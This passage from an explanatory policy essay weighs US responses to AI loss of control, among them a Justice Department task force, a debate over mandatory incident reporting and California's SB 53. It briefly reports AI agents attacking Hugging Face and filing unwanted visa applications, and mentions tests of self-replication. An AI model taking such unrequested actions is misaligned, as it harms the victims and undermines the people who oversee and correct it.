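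The Justice Department took the same approach. In a memo dated October 13 and published on November 5, it set up its own task force to combat the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the text). The attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised that "bad actors at home or abroad" would not manipulate the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications, however, agents had done something that nobody wanted, and no bad actor of this kind was involved.

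However, Clayton's answers on CNBC are a poor guide to his priorities, because the interviewer had asked about espionage. The next day, in an interview with Lara Trump, he discussed autonomous agents that compromise websites. He rejected the idea that their autonomy excuses the developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also said that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, and used the visa applications to explain why.

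There are also good reasons to treat the incidents as security failures. None of them was a loss of control by the international report's definition, because the companies could stop their agents. A break-in does the same damage and requires the same repairs whether a person or a program chose the target. Existing law covers negligence and intrusion, so officials can use these familiar categories to act without waiting for philosophers and engineers to agree on what control means.

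But these categories leave out the tendency in the model that led agents to attack Hugging Face. Patching the company's systems protects the company, but the tendency remains and may appear somewhere else. Holding developers responsible gives them a reason to remove it, provided they know how. Bengio and colleagues describe removing it as an open scientific problem.

A practical test is whether a measure would still apply if no person had meant any harm.

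| American response | Applies when nobody intended harm? | Adds a binding duty for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, through controls and outside assessments | No |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China | Yes, if both sides report accidents | No |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | Partly, since it helps victims but doesn't change the agents | No |
| Justice Department task force | Rarely, since its stated purpose is to combat misuse | No, it enforces existing law |
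| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes | Yes, but only under consideration |

By this test, the government had recognised the problem but had not yet committed to much. The measures best suited to loss of control were voluntary or undecided, and the one backed by prosecutors targeted human wrongdoers. The main open decision is whether to make reporting mandatory. The Force can propose only what existing powers allow, so a general duty to report might require a new law, which the Force has no mandate to request.

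In November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The post seems to have been about states that might profit from data centres, so it shows little about his view of rogue agents. His dismissal of the September warnings is better evidence, because there he treated a slowdown as something that would benefit China.

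He had also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use that term for the hypothetical kind of machine that the group in Ottawa discussed, but American officials now use it for every chatbot. Anyone searching later documents for the first official mention of superintelligence will find thousands of uses of the term, most of them unrelated to loss of control.

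### Three dates for loss of control

| Loss of control | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | October 2016 | A White House report considers superintelligent machines and sets the worry aside |
| Measured | By mid-2025 | Britain's AISI scores models on the steps of self-replication |
| Acted on | August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk begin to apply |

The date for measurement refers to tests of what AI models are able to do. AISI's result on unrequested attacks, which measures behaviour, came more than a year later. The European date also needs qualifying. Companies may choose whether to sign the code of practice that names loss of control. The Act behind it imposes binding duties, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

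The first binding US rule on loss of control came from California. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The federal government's accord, its dialogue with China and its two task forces created no comparable requirement.
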